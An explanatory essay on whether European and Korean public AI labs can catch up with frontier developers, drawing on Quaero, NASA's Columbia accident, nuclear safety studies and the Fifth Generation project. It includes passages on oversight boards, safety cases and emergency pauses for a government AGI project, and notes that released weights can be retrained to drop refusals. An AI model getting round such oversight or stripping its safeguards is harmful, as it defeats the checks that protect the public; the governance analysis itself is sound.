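Quaero's organisers aimed to build multimedia search, which Google could not yet do, although critics sometimes describe the project as a copy of Google. The organisers' mistake was to rely on a gap in Google's 2005 product that Google could close before they launched. A search consultant told The Economist in 2006 that Google already wanted multimedia search as soon as possible. Google introduced search by image in 2011, while Quaero was still running.

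How fast the leader improves matters more than whether the newcomer is imitating it. Successful programmes have also set out to compete with a rival's product, as Airbus did with Boeing's airliners. An airliner can stay in production for decades, so a newcomer that needs ten years to build one may still face much the same competing aircraft it planned for.

A simple model shows how much. Suppose a newcomer is G years behind the leader. Each year it makes as much progress as the leader makes in v years. If v is greater than 1, the time it needs to catch up is

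G ÷ (v − 1)

A lab that starts two years behind catches up in four years if it moves one and a half times as fast as the leader, but if it only matches the leader's speed, it stays two years behind however good its models become. Copying is usually easier than inventing, so a follower may move much faster than the leader at first, then lose some of that speed advantage as the gap narrows.

South Korea has already faced this problem in AI. Its foundation model project defined its target as a share of the leading models' performance, so every advance abroad raised the level Korean developers had to reach. Lee reports that the government has since acknowledged that the field changed dramatically, particularly after Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared. The government kept the project alongside the planned frontier programme, partly because cancelling it could waste the skills Korean developers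 had built over the past year.

Choi Kyoung-jin, of Gachon University, pointed out that the first project was also meant to produce a frontier model. He wants the government to define what the new programme should achieve and how long that will take, and to consider upgrading existing models. His advice seems right, because if the new programme aims at whichever model leads in March 2027, its managers will probably have to revise the target too.

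### Partners who want different things

The evidence for conflicting interests among the partners is stronger than for any other problem in Quaero's history, and the conflict continued after Germany left. In its 2008 decision, the Commission said the market would not support Quaero without aid because of "divergent interests within the consortium" and doubts about the project's chances of success, and it treated this as a reason to allow the aid. Although public money can bring together firms that would gain from cooperating but would not do so on their own, it does not determine which firm gets its way when they disagree.

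The states behind Airbus also had different interests, but they all needed an aeroplane that airlines would buy. A general-purpose AI model could unite partners in a similar way, because the same model can serve a government that wants it for hospitals and another that wants it for defence. In 2006, by contrast, building a text search engine and building a multimedia one were largely separate tasks.

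Partners in a public AI lab are more likely to fall out over who may use the finished model. Some will want open weights, which help local startups and researchers. Others may want to keep a model secret if it is good at finding security flaws, and nobody can recall weights after publication. EFAI's founders have promised open science before they know what their models will be able to do. A lab needs a rule for settling such disputes before they arise.

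Splitting a joint project can also be better than a bad compromise. Two German search specialists told DW in 2006 that two projects were viable, and one thought the projects might do better apart. The split at least let each country pursue its own plan.

### Money spread over many members

Quaero had 26 partners by the time Worldcrunch reviewed it. KIT's *Quaero* lists large firms, specialist suppliers, universities and France's national library among them. An equal split of the budget among the original 23 partners would have given each about €1.7 million a year. Olivier Galibert, an engineer at one of the bodies that evaluated the programme, said even its members found it difficult to navigate.

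According to IRIT's page, the organisers chose a broad programme because one technology, such as speech recognition, could serve several products, and because all the partners could share the large labelled datasets they needed for training and testing. The organisers also spent unusually heavily on evaluation, comparing their systems with the best elsewhere. Nearly half the staff worked in a shared core group. Jean-Pierre Gérault, whose company ran a rival consortium for digitising archives, thought the mistake was putting a large company in charge, because he considered large companies bad at collaborating.

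Spreading money across several firms has often worked, as in the American programmes that Hufbauer and Jung graded highly. But the firms in those programmes competed with one another, and a funder could drop the weaker ones, whereas Quaero's members each had an agreed share of a common plan.

The method is much less suitable for training a single very large model. Twenty groups that each have a twentieth of the necessary computing power can train twenty small models, but coordination cannot turn those into one frontier model. OpenEuroLLM, a European project that began in 2025 to build open multilingual models, has about 20 partners and a budget of €37.4 million. This arrangement is a reasonable way to support research on many languages, but the budget is far too small for a frontier model.

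In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki proposed a single European institute with about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips at no more than five linked sites. They thought it would need that many to be competitive by 2026, and said the proposal was ten times as ambitious as the EU's existing plans for AI supercomputers. Each superchip contains two GPUs, so the institute would have about 35 times as many GPUs as EFAI's promised computing time would occupy.

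### Approval that takes longer than the technology

The Commission approved the French programme 35 months after the announcement, but the partners had spent the first 20 of those months failing to agree on a joint project. Theseus got its approval within seven months of the split, while the French programme took 15. Subsidy rules probably added to the delay, but they can't explain why two countries that left the same project at the same time had such different waits.

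The model above shows why waiting is so costly. If a lab makes no progress for D years before it starts, the leader moves D years further ahead, and the total time to catch up becomes

D + (G + D) ÷ (v − 1)

A lab that starts two years behind and moves one and a half times as fast as the frontier needs four years to catch up. A one-year delay raises that to seven, because the lab loses the year itself and then needs two more to close the wider gap.

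Airbus could withstand slow governments because aircraft changed slowly, but AI developers release new models every few months. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reports that deadline from the EU's AI envoy. It would pass twice during a delay as long as Quaero's. Reddel and Pataki call late delivery of infrastructure a chronic problem in the EU, from energy to cloud computing. The Commission's record with Theseus suggests that it can approve EFAI quickly, as it has promised, if the founders first agree on what they want approved.

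### What it would cost to reach the frontier

The Centre for Future Generations' *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* estimated that a world-class AI developer would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, about a third of the EU's seven-year research programme. South Korea's frontier budget is roughly a tenth of that sum, and EFAI's first billion is about 3%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $49 billion on research and development in 2024, so a lab with the full sum spread over three years would have had about a quarter of Alphabet's annual research budget. That budget also covers maps, phones and advertising, but Alphabet's rivals have large budgets too.

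The estimate dates from autumn 2024, so it is probably too low now. If the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold a year, it rises about twelvefold in two years. Some of a lab's other costs, such as salaries, will not grow as fast.

The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, by contrast, falls over time because chips improve, researchers find more efficient training methods, and later developers can learn from published models. If, for illustration, this cost fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years a lab could match today's best model for a ninth of what it would cost now. Matching the best model available by then would cost about 110 times that reduced amount.

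A delay can therefore ruin a plan to lead, but it lowers the cost of supplying a dependable older model. South Korea's revised target is between these two aims, because the open-weight models it now follows also keep improving.

The economics blog Silicon Continent favours staying several tiers behind the leaders, so that Europe keeps some choice without paying to compete. One reader, who had co-written a proposal for a "CERN for AI", a joint European institute modelled on the particle physics laboratory, replied that they no longer supported a publicly funded attempt to compete directly at the frontier. They also distrusted plans that rely on open models, because Chinese ones seemed to do worse in independent tests than their developers reported and to be falling further behind. They wanted Europe to build more computing capacity instead. Another reader worried that a public competitor would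 mainly hurt Mistral, a private French developer, and then fail.

These objections are reasonable, but they apply to different plans. More computing capacity would be useful at almost any distance from the frontier, but a public lab that takes customers from Mistral could leave Europe with a weaker supplier than it has now.

### Could a new method or a narrow start close the gap?

Supporters of public labs can reply that a lab need not follow the leaders' route. A better training method might need much less computing power, and a lab that begins with one neglected use might expand from there. EFAI and SPRIND both rely on some version of this argument.

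Quaero tried to compete with Google by building tools to search pictures and speech. Its organisers were right that people would want these tools, but Google could build them too, and it had more engineers and many more users to test them on. A new method gives a lasting advantage only if rivals cannot copy it quickly. AI developers can often copy a published method within months, so a lab committed to open science would find it hard to stay ahead for long. This matters much less if the lab's purpose is safety, because a method that makes models more reliable does the most good when every developer copies it.

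Starting narrow worked better in Quaero, where speech search and media monitoring found users within about three years. But these products did not grow into a general search engine, and nobody at the companies seems to have expected them to. For AI, Reddel and Pataki suggest starting with safety. They cite a RAND analysis that found leading companies invest far more in capability than in safety, and they think a European institute could quickly overtake them in safety. The institute would still have to attract researchers. One study they cite found that 55% of top AI talent is in the United States and Britain, so they recommend hiring prominent researchers who would draw others, as the British and American AI safety institutes did.

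The best evidence that followers can get close to the frontier comes from China, whose open-weight developers are only months behind the leaders despite American restrictions on the chips they can buy. Most of these developers are companies with a huge home market, fierce local competition and experienced engineers. Their success makes it hard to argue that only the richest American firms can build strong models. It is weaker evidence that a new consortium could catch up, because the consortium would first have to hire its staff and get its legal structure approved.

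### How far behind is too far?

Whether safety research needs a frontier model depends on the problem. A lab can study many kinds of failure, and test ways of preventing them, on models that are a year or two old. But some dangerous abilities appear only in the strongest models. A lab without such a model would need access to someone else's, or would have to guess whether its methods still work at that level. Its caution would also put little commercial pressure on the leaders if customers thought its models were too weak to switch to.

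A public project far behind the frontier should also have less effect on the race between companies, since a leading developer has more reason to hurry when a rival might overtake it. Quaero's effect on Google is uncertain. The Economist predicted that the project would make the search business more competitive simply by existing, but Google already had strong reasons to improve. Governments may respond more readily than companies. *Retour sur Quaero* lists search research programmes that took shape in Norway, Japan, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Spain after the announcement, though it does not establish that Quaero caused any of them.

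How much leverage a public model gives a government depends on what the government would use it for. An older model may be enough to keep a public service running if a foreign supplier cuts off access. South Korea also wants its frontier programme to help defend against cyberattacks, but a model two years behind could miss flaws that an attacker with a newer one would find. Bargaining with a foreign developer is harder still, because the developer knows how good the domestic model is and will take a threat to switch seriously only if banks and security services could manage with that model.

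## Whether state ownership strengthens the incentive to be safe

Fines, lawsuits, lost customers and funders who ask to see test results all give a developer a reason to prevent harm from its models. State ownership strengthens some of these incentives and weakens others.

Quaero, the Fifth Generation project and Minitel provide almost no evidence on whether state ownership strengthens the incentive to be safe, because their managers faced no hazard comparable to a model that can help an attacker break into a hospital's computers. A bad answer from Quaero would have wasted a few minutes of someone's time, and a faulty Fifth Generation prototype would mostly have inconvenienced its engineers. Better evidence comes from more dangerous things that states run, including power plants, water systems, nuclear reactors and spacecraft.

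### Why a public developer might be more careful

The usual argument is that a public lab has no investors to satisfy, so it could hold back a model for more testing. This would make its models safer only if its funding doesn't depend on releasing something and its managers choose to spend the extra time on safety. EFAI only partly meets the first condition because, although it is a non-profit, some of its money comes from companies, and it will presumably want them to renew their funding.

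Supporters can also argue that a government bears more of the cost of an accident than a company does. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so its shareholders have little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost ten times the company's value or a hundred times. Lawmakers sometimes lower that limit further. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) studied the Price-Anderson Act, which requires American commercial nuclear plants to carry insurance (about $660 million at the time) and limits what they owe after an accident. A government has to treat the injured and clean up regardless of the cost, and then answer to voters.

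Voters can punish a government only if the harm falls on them, arrives soon enough and has an obvious cause. A minister who approves a model that criminals then use against banks on another continent would probably face no political consequences, and one whose decision leads to a disaster ten years later may already have retired.

A public lab can also publish more. Companies have a reason to keep a good safety method to themselves, and a stronger reason to hide an embarrassing test result. A lab that doesn't need to beat its competitors could publish both, and other developers could use the method. But officials would have to allow bad results to be published, and the work would have to stay unclassified.

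### Why it might be less careful

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) explains why a public body might break safety rules more often than a company. It starts from the standard economic assumption that an organisation obeys a rule when obeying costs less than it expects to lose by disobeying. A pollution filter costs the same for a city's power plant as for a company's. But the city's managers have to persuade politicians to pay for it, whereas a company can often pass the cost on to its customers.

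The city also risks less by breaking the rule. Regulators are less willing to punish another part of government, partly because taxpayers pay the fine. A public body has fewer customers and no shareholders to lose, and it is more likely to win if it appeals to politicians or the courts. A regulator can threaten to close a company, but Konisky and Teodoro note that the US Environmental Protection Agency could hardly threaten to shut down the Navy.

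We can write this argument, together with the supporters' claim that governments care about harm to citizens, as a single condition. A developer pays for a safety measure if

C < p(F + L) + wH

C is the cost of the measure, including the effort of getting the money approved. If the developer skips the measure, p is the chance of a penalty, F is the fine, and L is the business it would lose as a result. H is the expected harm to other people that the measure prevents, and w is the share of H that the developer counts as its own loss.

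Suppose a safety measure costs €10 million, the fine for skipping it is €30 million, and a company that is fined also loses €20 million in business. A company with a 25% chance of being fined expects to lose €12.5 million by skipping the measure, so it will pay for the measure even if it cares nothing about the harm. A public lab must spend another €2 million persuading its ministry, which raises the cost to €12 million. It has no business to lose and only a 20% chance of being fined, so it expects to lose €6 million by skipping the measure. If the measure prevents €100 million of expected harm, the lab will pay for it only if it counts at least 6% of that harm as its own loss.

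Supporters of public labs would call 6% a low bar for a democratic government. Critics would reply that the lab's managers make most of these decisions and worry about their budgets and careers, as people in companies do. With these numbers, state ownership makes the lab safer only if concern for the public influences the people who decide what to test.

A government's legal immunity can make the penalty for causing harm smaller or less likely. People can often sue a government only where it has agreed to let them, and Konisky and Teodoro cite research showing that American courts impose lower civil penalties on government-owned polluters. This difference matters for AI only if private labs fear lawsuits. Private firms can also get legal protection, as nuclear companies did under the Price-Anderson Act, and a private national champion would be well placed to ask for it.

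Secrecy is more likely in a public project with military or intelligence uses. It weakens safety if outsiders would have caught problems that insiders missed or hid. Davies and Probst, in *Regulating Government*, say the US Department of Energy's nuclear sites have the worst hazardous waste problems in the country. Much of that waste came from making nuclear weapons, largely in secret, although making plutonium would have produced dangerous waste even without secrecy. Some secrecy also makes AI safer, because a thief who copies a model's weights can use the model without the developer's controls. A RAND report found that companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing weights unless their own government helps.

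Governments also set deadlines for the sake of prestige, and a public lab needs results that politicians can see to secure next year's budget. These pressures become dangerous when staff cannot move the date and funders notice a late launch more readily than a skipped test. NASA's loss of the space shuttle Columbia, discussed below, is the best-documented example.

### How public bodies comply with environmental law

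Konisky and Teodoro tested their theory on two American laws that apply equally to public and private facilities. They studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 346 of the plants, 186 of the hospitals and almost nine in ten of the utilities. The study controlled for the U.S. state, the year, each facility's record the year before, and local conditions such as poverty and unemployment.

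| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation of air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority violation of air rules | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations by water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment for breaking air rules | 1% less likely | No |
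| Fine for breaking air rules | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action for breaking water rules | 3% less likely | No |

The gaps are smaller in absolute terms than the percentages suggest. For each kind of air violation, the difference was about one percentage point, against average annual rates of 11% and 5%. A public water utility could expect one more health violation every 50 years than a private one. But all four compliance measures favour private owners, and the evidence on fines fits the theory that regulators treat other parts of government more leniently.

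The monitoring violations are the most relevant to AI. A utility commits one when its staff take too few water samples, test them badly or report the results late. Konisky and Teodoro consider these a better sign of how ownership affects behaviour than health violations, because a utility with a polluted river may break health limits even if it is well managed. An AI lab that runs fewer tests than it promised, or reports the results late, fails in much the same way. If the pattern carries over, regulators' first concern should be whether a public lab tests and reports as promised.

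Comparing public and private hospitals under the same law removes many differences unrelated to ownership, but not all, because nobody assigned the owners at random. Public hospitals often treat patients whom private ones turn away, and towns may run water systems that no company wants to buy. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air study to every type of large facility, public ones still did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They think this is because the wider group was so varied.

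Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, including 302 of the 346 power plants. A national AI lab would have more money than a town's waterworks and far more attention from journalists, which might make it more careful. But it would also have more powerful political allies, who could exempt it from the rules. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the federal government, lost a series of court and administrative rulings over a dam that conflicted with environmental law. It then got Congress to exempt the dam.

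Davies and Probst report that public bodies account for two-thirds of the major facilities in serious breach of the Clean Water Act. Local governments own most sewage works, so that share alone is weak evidence that public bodies comply less. But they also found that public bodies were more likely than private ones to break the law, which agrees with the other study.

The European Commission has this conflict of interest because it helped to found EFAI and also enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its officials may be much less willing to fine a lab that their president has praised than to fine an American company.

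### What nuclear power shows about owners and markets

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to independent companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some politicians feared that the new owners would neglect safety to increase profits.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing changes in safety at reactors that were sold with changes over the same years at reactors that stayed with regulated utilities. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected every reactor, such as better equipment or stricter inspectors. She found that the sold reactors had fewer malfunctions that caused unplanned changes in power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and that their workers received less radiation. The estimates were imprecise because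 such events are rare, but safety did not appear to get worse on any of these measures.

She attributes the improvement in safety to accidents becoming more expensive for the owner. A reactor costs a lot to build but little to run, so the new companies made a large profit each day it operated and lost that profit whenever a malfunction or a regulator shut it down. The old utilities could recover their costs through regulated prices, so a shutdown hurt them less. The new owners also increased the reactors' output by about 10 percentage points, so the improvement didn't come simply from running the reactors less.

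A later paper, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), weakens the finding. It corrects several problems with the data and methods in research on unplanned emergency shutdowns, one of the main measures of reactor safety. With those corrections, the estimated benefit of the sales is much smaller, and it is no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 are left out. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that profit-seeking owners did not run the reactors carelessly, but only weak evidence that they ran them more safely.

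Neither study compares state ownership with private ownership. Hausman measured the effect of exposing owners to market prices. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) points out that "public utility" means a company that provides a public service, whoever owns it, and most of the sellers were already private. People who cite Hausman's study as evidence that private companies are safer than governments have misunderstood the phrase.

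Benson extended the comparison to reactors in almost every country that has them, and recorded whether the majority owner was public or private. Opening electricity markets to competition was associated with much more reliable reactors in the United States and Canada, but with little or no improvement elsewhere. In the early 1990s, researchers attributed France's better reliability to its single national monopoly, which built standard reactors and could share lessons between them. But from 2009 to 2018, French reactors were available 73% of the time, compared with 92% for American ones.

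Reliability is only loosely related to safety, since closing a reactor to inspect a crack makes it safer but less available. Still, a state monopoly first led and then trailed private American owners by a wide margin, so ownership alone can't explain how well a reactor performs.

The US Navy's reactors are the best example of a government running a dangerous technology well. *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* describes the Navy's safety record as extraordinary. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies set up and funded their own safety organisation, INPO, and chose a retired admiral, Eugene Wilkinson, as its first chief executive. The Navy's record shows that a secretive state body with no investors can be very safe, but we would need to compare it with other navies to work out which of its habits mattered.

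Hausman stresses that her explanation depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant. She also warns that rare catastrophes do not show up in her data, and that an owner who expects to close a plant soon might skip repairs. Her explanation currently fits frontier AI badly. A nuclear company makes money by keeping an existing reactor running, so caution is often profitable. An AI company makes much of its money by releasing the next model, and extra testing delays that income. If regulators could force a company to withdraw an unsafe model, its incentive would be closer to the one in her study. The same threat would have less effect on a public lab with no sales to lose.

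### Schedule pressure at NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, foam insulation had fallen from the fuel tank and damaged the heat protection on one wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* (2003), a chapter of its report on the accident, traces how the agency had come to accept foam loss even though its own rules did not allow it.

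The shuttle's specifications prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the crew, but on Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris damaged more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. The part of the tank that shed the fatal piece in 2003 had lost foam on about one flight in ten. Because the shuttles kept coming home, managers gradually came to treat lost foam as a repair job between flights rather than a danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance".

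In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit one of Atlantis's booster rockets. After the earlier losses it knew about, NASA had declared a formal anomaly, which engineers were supposed to fix or prove harmless before the next launch. This time managers only asked for a study of the cause. They set the deadline for after the next launch, then let it slip until after the following launch, Columbia's.

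The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the launch schedule had influenced this decision. The space station was late and over budget, and NASA was trying to win back the trust of Congress and the White House. It promised to launch a section of the station, Node 2, on 19 February 2004. The date was realistic when managers chose it in 2001, but technical faults and other delays used up the spare time. By late 2002, NASA needed ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the launch, and more than half the slides in monthly briefings to NASA's head were typically about how many spare days remained.

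Senior managers told the board that there had been no undue pressure, but their staff disagreed, and the board believed the staff. One employee said of the schedule that "even though you don't want it to affect decision-making, it probably does". Although Columbia's last mission was not to the station, managers planned to convert the shuttle for station flights as soon as it returned.

One accident cannot show how often political deadlines cause disasters, and the board studied this case because it ended badly. The board also had no privately run shuttle to compare it with, and a company with an impatient customer might have made the same choices. The Apollo programme also had a political deadline, which a president had chosen largely for prestige. It landed astronauts on the moon in time, though three others had died in a fire during a ground test.

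The board's account explains in detail how pressure from politicians can reach engineers who never meet them. Congress wanted proof that NASA could keep to a budget, and managers turned that demand into a deadline, which made every delay harder to accept, even though nobody in Congress had asked NASA to ignore the foam. Something similar could happen to a public AI lab if a minister promised a model in time for a summit or an election.

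Competitions for public money can create their own deadlines, such as the next elimination round in South Korea's foundation model project. If judges score only what the models can do, a team gains nothing by running a test that might reveal a reason to delay. Judges could correct this by giving marks for safety testing and allowing a team to finish late when it finds a serious problem.

A lab can also meet a deadline by loosening its safety criteria. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, wrote that when engineers could not keep up with the schedule, "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments, the criteria are altered". If a new AI model exceeded the test score at which a lab considers a model dangerous, the lab could raise that threshold. Private labs can do this too, so a public lab has an advantage here only if someone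 outside it controls the criteria.

### Public AI projects and open weights

EFAI has not started work, so it has no models to test yet. Its founders gave broad reasons for building it. The Élysée announcement calls AI a foundation for Europe's industrial competitiveness, scientific leadership and "democratic resilience". According to CFG, the earlier plan for a European frontier project promised models more reliable and "more aligned with our values".

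More reliable models would be useful in hospitals, but they would also make fewer mistakes for someone planning a cyberattack, so greater reliability does not necessarily make a model safer. Aims like reliability will affect safety once the lab turns them into rules about which tests a model must pass and who can stop a release.

The founders' commitment to open science already matters for safety, and Apertus, OpenEuroLLM and EUROPA also favour openness. Public projects choose openness partly because taxpayers paid for the result and partly because local companies can build on it.

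Publishing the weights makes independent evaluation much easier, because researchers can test the model without the developer's permission and the developer cannot stop them from publishing a bad result. Apertus's developers also published its training data, which lets outsiders look for the source of a bias or of dangerous knowledge. Publishing both is the strongest form of the transparency that supporters expect from public developers. A regulator's reluctance to criticise its own government's lab matters less when anyone can inspect the model.

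A developer cannot take back model weights once it has published them. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, anyone with some skill can retrain the model to answer requests it used to refuse. All the important safety testing therefore has to happen before publication, and testers have to assume users will remove the safeguards.

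How much this matters depends on what people can already download. Stronger Chinese models are freely available, so publishing Apertus probably gave criminals very little they did not already have. But if EUROPA reaches the frontier, its developers could be the first to publish a model with some dangerous ability, and the harmless release of Apertus would not help predict the consequences.

Public projects should therefore decide, before training starts, what they will do with a model that fails its tests. They could publish a weaker version, give approved researchers access to the full one, or wait until other developers have released something equally capable. A promise to publish the weights in every case would remove these options. In a consortium such as OpenEuroLLM, the members also need to agree which of them tests the model and whether a single partner can delay publication.

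South Korea has a reason to keep the weights of its frontier model secret. The government wants the model partly for cyber defence, and a model that finds security flaws for a defender will find them for an attacker too. If the weights are secret, outside researchers will need formal access to check the model's safety. The science ministry would then fund the developer, set its goals and decide who may inspect its work.

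### Safeguards for a government-run project

The most detailed proposal concerns a more extreme case than any current project. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how the US government should run a single national project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual tasks. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance, and does not argue for or against such a project.

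Her plan centres on a board of technical experts. Congress would give it the legal power to approve or refuse important decisions, especially whether to train a new model or give an existing one more freedom to act. At fixed points in development, the project's leaders would have to present a safety case, a documented argument that the next step is safe enough. Technical staff and leaders could also order an emergency pause.

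An episode described by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board shows why the power to refuse matters. At the review before the flight that preceded Columbia's, NASA's head of safety questioned the argument for flying with the foam problem. Those present agreed to call the foam an "accepted risk", and the shuttle flew. NASA had a safety official in the room, but it lacked someone independent of the schedule who would stop the launch unless engineers could show that it was safe.

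The board's chairman, Hal Gehman, blamed the accident partly on "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances", as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. His board recommended an independent engineering authority and said it had no confidence that the shuttle could fly safely for more than a few years if NASA relied on staff being more vigilant after the accident.

A binding board would be a good safeguard against political deadlines if its members were independent of the people who set those deadlines. They would need fixed terms, and the ministry that funds the lab should not choose them alone. The board would be less useful if a government could change the law to override it, as Congress did for the Tennessee Valley Authority's dam. But changing a law takes longer than overruling an official and happens in public, so ministers would have to explain why they had overridden their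 own experts.

To deal with hidden information, Hastings-Woodhouse would have technical teams report dangerous abilities to the board at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list, and whenever effective compute grew by a set amount. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. At the time, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time this doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. During a hundredfold increase, these rules would require six, three and two rounds of tests, respectively.

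For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. Employees who disagreed with a safety decision could also raise a formal objection anonymously through a representative. She wants the project to resolve each objection as well as record it.

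A channel like that might have helped the NASA workers who doubted the schedule but told only the accident investigators. It would do little about the monitoring violations in Konisky and Teodoro's study, where staff failed to run or report the required tests. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes addressing that problem with internal auditors and a risk team separate from the people responsible for reducing the risks, but both groups would still work for the project or the government behind it. Inspectors from another country's AI safety institute would be more independent, though a secret project would probably not let them in.

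CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European institute with two independent expert boards. One would check that its research still served its mission, and the other would advise on building and releasing larger systems. The member countries would keep ultimate control. This is easier for governments to accept than giving experts the final say, and it leaves the decision with people whom voters can remove. But ministers who want a model by a certain date could ignore the advice.

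CFG also wants the institute to improve Europe's competitiveness and security "from day one". Taxpayers can reasonably ask for this, but it brings back the pressure for visible results that a public lab was supposed to avoid. A government could reduce that pressure by guaranteeing the budget for several years and treating a well-justified decision not to release a model as a success. It could also fund safety research separately, so that the safety team would not lose its funding if it recommended a pause.

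None of these proposals does much about legal immunity. A government could address it in the law that creates the lab, by letting people sue the lab on the same terms as a private developer and letting an outside regulator shut down a model. Fines would be less useful because taxpayers would pay them, whereas a shutdown would at least embarrass the ministers responsible.

A board that uses its powers will slow the lab down, and delays are damaging for a lab that starts behind, as the discussion of Quaero showed. Founders who have promised to catch up with the leading companies will find reasons to overrule the board. A lab created mainly for safety research could accept the delay much more easily, so the founders should decide which kind of lab they want before they appoint anyone to the board.

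## How the Fifth Generation project changed what other governments did

Even a careful public lab could make AI less safe if it led other governments to hurry. Japan's Fifth Generation project helped prompt other governments to start several response programmes within about two and a half years, before anyone knew whether the project's computers would be useful.

### What Japan planned

During the 1970s, Japan's trade ministry, MITI, used its computer projects mainly to help the country's manufacturers catch up with foreign ones. By 1979 they largely had, and officials wanted the next project to contribute original research to world science, even at a higher risk of failure. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces an official account by Koichi Furukawa, a computer scientist who worked on the project. A planning committee and its subcommittee held well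 over a hundred meetings before the ministry presented the plan at an international conference in Tokyo in October 1981.

The name "Fifth Generation" came from grouping computers by their parts. The first generation used vacuum tubes, the second transistors, the third integrated circuits and the fourth much denser chips. The planners also wanted the fifth to work differently, using many processors at once to draw conclusions from stored knowledge, whereas ordinary computers carry out instructions one after another.

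They chose logic programming as the method. In most programming languages, the programmer writes the steps the computer must follow. In a logic language such as Prolog, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer finds the steps itself. Suppose the facts are that Aiko is Ben's parent and Ben is Chie's parent. The rule is that X is Z's grandparent if X is the parent of some Y, and Y is the parent of Z. When a user asks who Chie's grandparent is, the computer looks for an X and a Y that satisfy the rule, and finds Aiko.

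Each use of a rule is one logical inference. The planners aimed to build a prototype with about 1,000 processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second.

Logic seemed to suit parallel computers because different processors can often check different rules at the same time. But Prolog gave programmers no good way to describe tasks that run side by side and wait for each other's results. The researcher Ueda solved this with a new language in which each rule starts with a test. Once a rule passes its test, the program commits to that rule and drops the alternatives. This makes the work much easier to divide between processors, but unlike a Prolog program, it can't go back and try every other possibility. Furukawa considered this language the most important achievement behind the project's success.

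The ministry and private companies set up a research institute, ICOT, which started in April 1982 with about 40 researchers on loan from industry. They first built workstations with a single processor for running Prolog, then parallel inference machines that ran KL1, a practical version of Ueda's language. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes the finished system, which had about 1,000 processors and an operating system that shared out the work between them. Researchers tried it on legal reasoning and genetic data. On many problems it ran dozens or hundreds of times faster than a single processor.

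The project took eleven years, one more than planned, and cost about 54 billion yen. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) put the cost at $417 million.

### Commercial failure and research success

Edward Feigenbaum, an American AI researcher, helped to evaluate the project after its planned ten years. He and his colleagues reported a speed of 150 million inferences a second, near the bottom of the planned range, and thought KL1 was an excellent system for parallel logic programming. But all the applications were still demonstrations. The computer makers that had lent engineers to the project became disenchanted because customers had little use for the results and few programmers elsewhere used logic languages.

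Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces the June 1992 New York Times report that did much to shape the project's reputation. According to the report, the project's path had looked wise in 1982 but no longer matched the computer industry's direction ten years later. The Japanese government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners, but few could make full use of it because the large programs needed ICOT's machines. A two-year follow-on project began in 1993 to make the software run on ordinary Unix computers.

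Philip Treleaven, a computer scientist at University College London, called the project a major success in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (1992). He accepted that critics could fault its reliance on logic and its forecasts for speech recognition. He most valued the planning, which had brought together Japan's leading experts, collected the best foreign research and given the results to Japanese industry. The New York Times reported that the project had trained hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands. Ishikawa says it employed around 100, so the Times figure presumably includes people who rotated through ICOT or worked on the project at their own companies.

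The two verdicts are compatible because one is about sales and the other is about research. Donahue adds in *The Next Generation Computer* that American visitors judged the work by American AI research goals and did not realise that the Japanese had different ones.

### How an open project came to look like a threat

Colin Garvey, a historian of AI, argues that foreigners misunderstood the project from the start, partly because some had reasons to misrepresent it. He describes it as the first large national AI project free from military influence and corporate profit motives. MITI invited foreign institutes to take part, and ICOT presented its interim results at international meetings. The plan included no commercial products. Many American experts still portrayed it as a threat to their country's lead in computing, and policymakers in several countries believed them.

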